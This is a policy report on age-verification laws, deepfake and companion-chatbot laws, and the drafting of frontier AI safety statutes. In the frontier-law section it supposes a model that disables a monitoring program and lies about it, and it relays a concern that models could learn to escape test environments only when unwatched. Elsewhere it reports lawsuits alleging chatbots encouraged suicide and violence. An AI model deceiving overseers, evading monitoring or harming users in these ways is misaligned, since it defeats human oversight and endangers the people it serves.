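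Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* examined Yoti, the most widely used age-checking company in the United States. Yoti collected details about each visitor's browser and device that could probably identify the device later, and it passed information to other companies. When a visitor used a credit card, the payment company Stripe could also see which website they were trying to enter. Yoti said it had fixed this after the researchers reported it.

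In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord exposed images of users' identity documents. A similar breach at an adult website's contractor could expose people's sexual interests along with their names. However, many of the American age-check laws require companies to delete such records, unlike South Korea's real-name rule.

### Who completes a check

In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested how many adults would complete each kind of age check. They recruited 1,635 people through advertisements on Reddit, Meta's platforms and a network of pornographic websites, and told them they would watch clips from R-rated romantic films. Participants first had to prove their age to AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had invented. No document or photograph left a participant's device.

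| Randomly assigned check | Completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Email address | 86% |
| Face scan | 51% |
| Identity document | 23% to 27% |
| Identity document and a live check of the person's face | 18% |

The figures for identity documents are a range because some participants also read a promise that AgeGuardian would use their data only to check their age, or would delete it afterwards. These promises made no significant difference. In a presentation of the results, Lin quotes one participant who disliked the idea of a government document being "tied to what I watch online".

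The percentages may not carry over to real adult websites. People may try harder to reach pornography than to reach a film clip in a study, and they may trust a well-known checking company more than an unfamiliar one. On the other hand, an R-rated romance is much less embarrassing than pornography. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact figures. It suggests that a site requiring identity documents could lose most of its adult visitors, giving it a strong commercial reason to break the law if it does not expect a penalty.

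Many sites seem to take that risk. In August 2025 the Georgia Tech researchers visited the million most popular websites from Texas and Georgia, which require checks, and from New York, which does not. Among sites that labeled themselves as adult, they detected a known checking service on only 14.8 percent in Texas and 13.7 percent in Georgia. These are minimum figures, because their software could miss a check that appears only after login. They also found checking services on more than 500 websites in New York, so some companies apply one state's rules to residents of another.

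### Where the viewing went

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer in another location. A person in Texas can use one to appear to be in New York, where Pornhub is open to everyone.

Lang and colleagues used Google searches to measure how people reacted to the laws. They estimated how much people in the states with new laws would have searched for each term without them, based on search trends in states that had no such laws. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than this estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher and searches for VPNs 23.6 percent higher. The pattern held under many other reasonable methods of analysis. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the published version, reports the same figures.

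Search data don't measure how much people watched. Google also works out a user's state from their internet connection, so a Texan using a VPN may be counted elsewhere. Part of the fall in searches for Pornhub could therefore come from people who kept using it.

Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners had agreed to let the research company Comscore track them. Comscore recorded each device's home area and its visits to websites, even when a VPN was on. Pornhub withdrew from states on different dates, which created a natural experiment. The researchers compared devices in 15 states that had new laws by the end of 2024 with devices in states where Pornhub was still open. For every 100 hours that people had previously spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, they then worked out what had happened to those hours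 one to two months later.

| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed at sites that never restricted access |
| 30 | Continued at sites that did, through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones |
| 10 | Ended |

The 30 hours are inferred, since Comscore did not record whether a VPN was on. The researchers attributed all the remaining time at restricted sites to VPNs, although some people may have passed a legal age check at one of the smaller sites. They found no sign that viewers had moved to obscure websites outside the top 25, a danger critics of the laws had often raised.

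The data also leave out private browsing windows, and 87 percent of the devices were computers, while Pornhub says that 92 percent of its American visits come from mobile devices. The records end before *Paxton*, which may have persuaded more sites to comply. Even so, they are the strongest evidence available on how adults responded. They confirm much of what the Supreme Court expected in 2004, except that XVideos did not even have to move overseas.

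The study covered only adults, who could legally view pornography, so the ten hours of viewing that ended are not evidence that the laws achieved their stated purpose. That reduction is a side effect, which people will judge according to their views on pornography.

### Why the effect on children is unknown

Comscore does not collect data on devices that belong to minors, Google's figures cannot be broken down by age, and Lin and colleagues tested only adults. Brown and colleagues found two conflicting pieces of indirect evidence about minors. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing by a smaller share than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may have behaved like the younger group. But viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without, which could mean that some children had been viewing these sites on the family computer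 and stopped.

The effect on the youngest children could be much larger than 10 percent. A ten-year-old who comes across Pornhub by accident probably does not have a VPN and may not know the name of another site. Such children also add almost nothing to total viewing hours, so a study of hours could miss the effect on them even if it included minors. If 900 regular viewers watch for an hour a week and 100 young children see one minute each, a law that kept out all of the children and nobody else would reduce total viewing by less than 0.2 percent.

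The effect could also be close to zero. A child who types "porn" into a search engine can still reach sites without checks, and older teenagers often see pornography on social media, which most of these laws do not cover. In the survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44 percent of teenagers who deliberately watched pornography did so weekly on pornographic websites, and 38 percent did so weekly on social media. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask children of different ages in states with and without these laws what they had seen, starting before the laws took effect.

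### The case for stronger checks

Supporters can accept most of these findings and still want age checks. Half of the viewing stayed at sites that disobeyed the law, so supporters can fairly argue for enforcing it. At the sites that did restrict access, about a fifth of the viewing time ended. Shops have long had to check the age of people who buy pornographic magazines, and few people think those rules are useless because some teenagers get around them.

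The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025), a conservative think tank, wants to add a second layer of age checks on the device. Apple, Google and Microsoft already know a good deal about their customers' identities, so a phone or computer could signal to each website whether its user is an adult. Users would not have to give every site a document, and they could not avoid the check with a VPN, because the device would send the same signal from any location. Brown and colleagues point out that nothing would force sites that ignore the law to act on the signal. If the device itself blocked those sites, it would work like the filters that the Supreme Court preferred in 2004.

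EFF (2026) opposes all age checks, arguing that they will do more harm than good, especially to young people, and that they undermine adults' right to speak and read freely. The studies of adult websites support its concern about adults but include too little about young people to support or refute the rest of its argument.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain is a test of national age-check rules enforced by a regulator. Parliament first required age checks for pornographic websites in 2017, but the government never brought that law into force, in part because it left out social media, according to the media scholar Thurman. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers both pornographic websites and social media. Services that carry pornography must ensure that children are "not normally able to encounter" it, and the regulator, Ofcom, requires checks that are "highly effective". *Assessing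 Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) lists face scans, payment cards, digital identities and checks by mobile networks among the accepted methods. A box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its website.

The checks began in July 2025. Pornhub introduced them, and its owner, Aylo, said in October that the site's British traffic had fallen by 77 percent. According to Ofcom's figures, daily VPN users more than doubled to about 1.4 million by mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, still well above the earlier level. Some of Pornhub's lost visitors were therefore probably still watching through VPNs that made them appear to be abroad. In February 2026, Aylo closed its sites to British users who had not already verified their age, and complained that competitors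 were ignoring the law. Because the law applies nationwide, researchers have no comparison group for measuring its effects.

The Act also led platforms to over-comply on content other than pornography. In August 2025 the BBC found that X and Reddit had hidden some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from people who had not proved their age.

Enforcement seems to matter. Lavermicocca and colleagues examined 154 popular adult websites from four European countries and found age checks on 69 of them in Britain, 38 in France, 7 in Germany and 4 in Italy. Germany has required strict checks since 2002, so a law alone does not make foreign websites comply. Fewer than half of the sites had checks in Britain, but the list included sites that were popular mainly in the other three countries.

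The researchers also tested whether they could pass the checks without valid proof of age. Ten of the 15 checking companies offered face scans, the most common method, and all ten accepted a false image in at least one test. Some of the successful attempts needed only cheap, widely available tools. The researchers concluded that many websites were collecting sensitive data for a check that gave children little protection. They acknowledged that regulators may only want to prevent casual access, which is a lower standard. Their tests show what a security specialist can do, but did not measure how many children try to fool a face scan or how often they succeed.

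## 2019 to 2026: Laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots

American states began to regulate deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people, in 2019. A federal judge struck down California's main election laws on deepfakes, and an appeals court has put Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools on hold. In 2025 and 2026 states turned to companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for a continuing, person-like relationship. Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, but nine of the laws take effect only in 2027, so most statements about their effects are predictions. Several of the chatbot laws rely on age checks like those that states now require of pornographic websites.

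### The evidence of harm

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual images. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic. Making one took some skill then, but "nudify" apps later needed only a single photo. In 2023 a classmate used such an app on pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and it took her about nine months to get the fake images off Snapchat. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress women and children in photos posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. That count included people in swimwear, so many of the pictures would fall outside the legal definition of an intimate image. But the images distress victims however many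 there are and whatever viewers do later.

Deepfakes have been used in elections too, but their effect is much less certain, and nobody has shown that one changed a result. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

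Two deaths did the most to start the campaign for chatbot laws. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach", according to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*. More lawsuits followed. In one, a father alleged that Google's Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then to kill himself, as Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported.

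Transcripts of individual conversations cannot show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. More than 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, and in a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, about seven in ten teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. Many of those who die would therefore have used one even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them may have received help they would not have sought elsewhere.

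The alarm about elections comes closest of the three to a moral panic. The alarm about chatbots is harder to classify, because some conversations are seriously dangerous and nobody knows how common they are.

### The first deepfake laws in court

In 2019 Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images to cover fakes, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California let victims of sexual deepfakes sue and restricted deceptive media about candidates in the 60 days before an election.

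California's later election laws failed in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with a cloned version of her voice. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. That September Newsom signed one law against distributing deceptive election material and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued, and two weeks later Judge John Mendez blocked the first law, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 Mendez struck down the distribution law under the First Amendment and the platform law under Section 230.

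Laws against sexual images have done better in court. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's ban on sharing real intimate images. The law restricted speech because of its content, so the court applied strict scrutiny. The law met that standard because it covered only people who intentionally shared a private picture without the subject's consent. States have also added narrow rules for AI. In 2025, New York made it a crime to use a minor's image or likeness to generate sexual material, WSKG (2025) reported.

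### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in spring 2025, with two votes against it in the House. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must remove copies too, according to FTC guidance reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) describes a website where victims can report platforms that miss the deadline.

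A removal request takes little effort, which helps a frightened teenager. For example, a person using Playboy's complaint page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, provides a signature, the location of the picture, contact details and a brief good-faith statement that the subject did not consent.

The procedure resembles the one for copyright notices under Section 512, but it gives the person who posted the material no way to object and get it restored. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith, while platforms that keep unlawful ones face FTC penalties. A moderator with two days to decide whether the person in a nude photograph agreed to its publication will usually find deletion safer.

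EFF and other civil-liberties groups predicted that people would use false complaints to remove journalism, art and satire. President Trump suggested such a use in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself "because nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not apply to most criticism of a president, but a hurried platform might remove such criticism without checking carefully.

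Newsroom America (2026) reported on May 20, a day after the removal duty began, that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Nobody seems to have published a count of the abusive images platforms have since removed, or of the lawful posts they removed by mistake.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

A Minnesota law, effective August 1, 2026, targets toolmakers. It prohibits companies from letting users create a realistic image that shows an identifiable person's intimate body part when the original photo did not show it. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously and only one House member opposed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Victims can sue, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each time someone accesses, downloads or uses the tool.

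The law applies whether or not the person in the picture consented. Masnick (2026), who runs the blog Techdirt, called it "ridiculously overbroad", though he also condemned the apps and Grok. In a Techdirt post of August 3, he added that the law could cover people who edit photos of themselves, and that legislators had ignored the model their own supreme court had approved in 2020. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version in February but opposed the final one.

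xAI sued on July 27 and told the court that it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing. The size of the penalty makes this believable. Suppose a tool handles ten million edits a year for people in Minnesota and its filters miss one prohibited picture in every million edits. The company could owe $5 million for ten pictures, although its filters are excellent by ordinary standards. Yet when the law took effect, Masnick could find no announcement of any change to Grok. The restriction was therefore a prediction by the company with the most to gain from it.

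Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. His main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state.

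On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so little can be inferred from it about whether the law is constitutional. xAI maintains that Grok has "rigorous protections" against such pictures and has begun to sue users who get around them, according to an MPR News report on the order (2026). Minnesota answered that products like Grok generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material.

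### What the chatbot laws have in common

New York passed the first companion-chatbot law in 2025. California followed that October with SB 243, the first to include special protections for young users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. By September 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington had also passed companion-chatbot laws.

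*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws. Each law requires a chatbot to tell users that it is an AI system and requires the provider to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to a crisis service. Ten add protections for minors, generally against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features such as points that reward longer use. Most of these states apply the protections only if the provider knows or should know that the user is under 18. Providers in Colorado and Georgia must also estimate users' ages, though in Georgia only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

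Connecticut's law instead prohibits a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar test in *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations, among other things. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might unintentionally ban minors from using such products at all. The same worry applies to Connecticut's law, because no developer can prove that a language model is incapable of producing a particular sentence.

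### California's and New York's second laws

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which its sponsors named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. A provider must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). From July 2027, a company that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits, publish a safety policy and turn off long-term memory by default. In an emergency it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

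A company that identifies minors and turns them away avoids nearly all of these duties. It only has to check ages and publish how it does so. A hypothetical small company that earns $20 a year from each of 10,000 teenagers, but would have to spend $300,000 a year on audits and other duties to serve them, saves $100,000 by excluding them. The children's privacy law of 1998 led general websites to ban children under 13 for the same reason. California, unlike the 1998 law, will not accept a birth date that a user types in. Apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone or computer, and websites will need something stronger, such as a face scan or an identity document.

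New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, regulates chatbots' speech in much more detail. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep secrets from adults. Others are common in ordinary conversation, such as expressing personal opinions, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, or suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional character who is alive. The state's attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship and can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

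The law avoids the gap in the 1998 privacy law, even though it defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. A company may offer the listed features only to a user who both is not a known minor and has had their age checked by an approved method. Adults who refuse a check must therefore use the children's version. Companies must offer at least one method that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the age-check data afterwards.

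Two of the bans could undermine the law's purpose. A chatbot may not use what it learned about a minor's health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has thought about overdosing and asks about a medicine on Tuesday, the chatbot may not use what she said on Monday. The ban on unprompted questions about feelings could also make it less likely to ask a user who seems desperate whether she is all right. New York's 2025 law still requires chatbots to respond to suicidal thoughts, and the attorney general could write rules to reconcile the two laws. Companies had only nine weeks between the signing and the effective date of January 1, 2027. LaCasse also noted the short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

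### A tutor, an innkeeper and an assistant

The definitions decide how far these laws reach. Consider three products:

- a homework tutor that remembers a pupil's progress and encourages them, but is designed to decline other subjects;
- an innkeeper in a fantasy game, whose lines a language model writes, who remembers players and talks only about the game;
- a general assistant that answers questions on any subject and remembers past conversations.

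California's definition of a companion chatbot, which SB 1119 kept from SB 243, covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by having human traits and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for narrow functions. New York's second law covers any generative AI system that a person can talk or write to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses".

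| Product | California | The five states | New York's second law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework tutor | Probably not covered | Fits the definition but probably exempt | Fits the definition, exemption uncertain |
| Innkeeper | Exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
| General assistant | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |

California's law may cover the tutor if its makers let it chat about the pupil's day, because it then starts to meet social needs. SB 1119 excludes colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education, but not a company that sells a tutor to families. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, raised the same problem before SB 243 became law, using the example of a hotel's virtual concierge. The concierge mainly does customer service, which is exempt, but if it is charming and remembers returning guests, it might also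 count as a companion. In New York, the exemption most likely to cover the tutor is for "research or technical assistance", but it applies only if the system is "unable to respond" on other topics, which is difficult to guarantee with a language model.

California's law exempts a game character only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. This gives studios a legal reason to make characters change the subject when a player mentions suicide. New York's law has no exemption for games. It bans characters that seem alive for minors and for any player whose age the studio has not checked, so a studio would break the law if its innkeeper complained to one of these players of tired feet. The studio could avoid the problem by writing the lines in advance, because the law covers only generative AI.

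All three definitions cover general assistants, the product most people use. Legislators may have intended this, since Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not sell as a companion.

### Google and the state bills

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled a new Oregon law but were less strict on companies. Except in Georgia, the bills exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have let Google and Meta avoid the rules for some of their products. The bills also limited who could sue, and several applied the protections for children only when a company was nearly certain of a user's age.

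Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Neither the company nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". His group objected to the wording on users' ages for a different reason. It thought Hawaii's version could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about what users do. Bagchi said any method of verifying that someone is a minor invades their privacy.

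Google lobbied, but the evidence does not show that it drafted all six bills. It also did not get everything it might have wanted. Five of the six states had chatbot laws by September, and Colorado's requires companies to estimate ages. Hawaii's is the only one of the twelve laws without exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions. Some of the shared content may also reflect agreement between Google and child-safety groups. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google asks Congress for disclaimers, bans on gamified rewards and a procedure for questions about self-harm, all of which appear in state laws that those groups support.

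Campaigners presented New York's bill as the opposite case. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said it was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". More than 20 organizations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed it. Despite their involvement, the bill had the problem with the twelve-hour rule.

### The argument over the laws

Supporters think legislators waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member who helped write SB 1119, said that what happened to Adam Raine "is not an edge case; it is a warning" (Office of Assemblymember Wicks, 2026). Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, thinks New York now protects children from AI more strongly than any other state (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

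The think tank ITIF urges policymakers to avoid a "moral panic" but supports some regulation. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that suicides and violence show a clear need for rules, and supports standards for conversations about suicide. She opposes age checks for everyone, time limits and rules against sycophancy. Instead, she proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on each device, which apps would have to respect. This would collect far less data than a face scan but, like a home filter, would protect only children whose parents set it up.

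Critics of the laws also disagree about parental controls. The federal CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026 by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots. Ambrose praises this requirement, but Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to it as a "one-size-fits-all mandate". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar minors from AI companions altogether. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) described the CHATBOT Act as an early test of whether Congress can write such rules without violating the First Amendment. After a burst of new AI bills in July, Constantin (2026), in *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, thought almost none were likely to pass.

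Families and states can also sue under older laws. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the claims in the chatbot lawsuits, which include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, Levy reported. These suits can compensate people for past harm, and courts can apply the older laws to new products, but the suits take years, and a family can usually sue only after it has been harmed.

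### Early effects on companies and users

Companies have changed their products, usually before any statute required them to. OpenAI introduced new safety features for teenagers in September 2025, days after the Raine family's suit. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating from users' behavior whether they were minors, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that companies were also lobbying for age-verification laws.

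Character.AI's ban looks like over-compliance, since California's new law required only disclosures, reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content. But the company also faced lawsuits from grieving families and a great deal of bad publicity, so it is unclear how much the law contributed to the ban. New York's wording is likely to cause more over-compliance. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

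Displacement is plausible because a teenager whom Character.AI turns away can use a general assistant, a foreign app or a model that runs on a home computer, but no published study has followed the users who left. There are also no established cases of repurposing, although the TAKE IT DOWN Act's complaint system offers an obvious opportunity for it.

California's age signal could become hard to remove from software. Apple, Google and Microsoft have to build it into their operating systems, and every app developer must then write code to receive it. Chatbots will be only one use of the signal, which would remain on people's phones even if a court later struck down the chatbot rules. Legislators could then easily attach new restrictions to it.

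New York's law instructs courts to sever any provision they strike down and keep the rest, which could leave a law that nobody voted for. A judge might well find that the state cannot forbid a chatbot to express opinions or play a character. The age-check requirement could then remain in force with far fewer listed dangers to justify it.

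## Drafting methods that limit side effects, and how well they have worked

Legislators have several standard methods for keeping a law from reaching beyond its purpose or outlasting its usefulness. Three states have used some of them in new laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and members of Congress have proposed others. The state laws are too new to provide much evidence of how well these methods work, so most of it comes from older statutes, some unrelated to technology.

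California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays its main duties until 2028. Under all three, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, so a drafting mistake in one is probably in the others too.

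Congress is under pressure to follow. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. By early December there were three major proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

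| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who can change the computing threshold | Official reports on the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Legislature | Yearly, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Legislature | Yearly, from 2028 |
| SB 315 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Legislature | Yearly, from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 72 hours | Commerce official, who may raise it | Yearly, on the market for outside evaluators |

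### Defining the harm

A law may last longer if it names a harmful act rather than a technology, because a law that names a technology can fail to cover whatever replaces it. South Korea's gaming ban, for example, did not cover phones. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is older than the web and still applies to intruders, but its ban on access "without authorization" was vague enough for companies to use against competitors.

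The state AI laws describe the harm much more precisely. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
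- without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, which would be hard to apply to ordinary business disputes. Only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties, so a competitor cannot sue under these provisions as Facebook and Lexmark did under earlier laws.

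This precision narrows the laws' coverage. If a model stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the laws might not cover the $2 billion loss, because the thefts could count as a million separate incidents. The laws also refer to crimes such as murder and theft, which depend on what a person intended, but do not specify how judges should apply that test to a model.

Careful wording cannot rid a statute of every assumption of its time. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, give the example of the Copyright Act of 1976, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed". Courts still struggle to apply it to works that people make with AI.

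### What a company must know

Two earlier laws had flawed knowledge standards. The one in the children's privacy law gave services a reason not to ask users' ages, and the one in the sex-trafficking law was so unclear that Craigslist closed its personals section.

California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois can start earlier, when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds that a model has disabled a monitoring program and lied about it, and the company then takes three weeks to decide how serious this was. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of those three weeks, but in New York it would have a much weaker excuse for waiting.

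The stricter standard will probably produce some unnecessary reports, but this is a milder form of over-compliance than deleting lawful posts, because the reports are confidential and nobody loses access to anything. New York also reduced the maximum fines. The original bill set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets them at $1 million and $3 million.

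A more serious problem is that a company can also be fined for breaking its own safety plan. This makes the plan enforceable but gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise little and use vague language. An honest incident report might reveal that the company had broken the plan.

Other industries have had mixed results with incident reporting. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites an inspector general's finding that many businesses joined a federal program for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Reporting has worked better in commercial aviation, where airlines share anonymous reports through Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, instead of directly with regulators or competitors. People who promptly report a near miss are also usually safe from discipline, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress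 Moves at Tech Pace* (2026). The state AI laws exempt reports from public-records requests but offer no similar leniency.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Canary Institute reads this as covering every escape from a test environment. It hopes developers would respond by training models not to try to escape, but warns this training could instead teach models to try only when nobody is watching. Either result would reduce the number of reports.

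### The computing threshold

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or basic calculations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. The threshold also exempts small companies without anyone having to judge their products.

Fixed numerical limits go out of date, as the 40-bit limit on exported encryption did. The United States also limited exports of fast computers in the 1990s, and presidents raised those limits several times as ordinary machines improved. In 1997 Congress required a six-month wait before each increase took effect. When Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 in August 1999, the desktop computer was over the limit for unrestricted sale to about 50 countries. The Clinton administration had announced a higher limit the month before, but it was not yet in effect.

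A computing threshold in an AI law can also cover too little, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A model trained with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations would then match one that once needed 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

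The threefold rate is an assumption, though it is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months across models from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Halving time | Yearly fall | Computing that matches 10^26 after three years |
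|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The estimate measures how well models predict text and leaves out methods of improving a model after it is trained, so it may understate recent progress. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains appear only at large scale, so small developers may be catching up more slowly than the table suggests.

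At the same time, companies keep training larger models. Dickinson and Frazier object that many more models than legislators intended have passed the threshold or soon will. Legislators have to raise the threshold as the leading developers use more computing if they want to cover only those few companies, but lower it if they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

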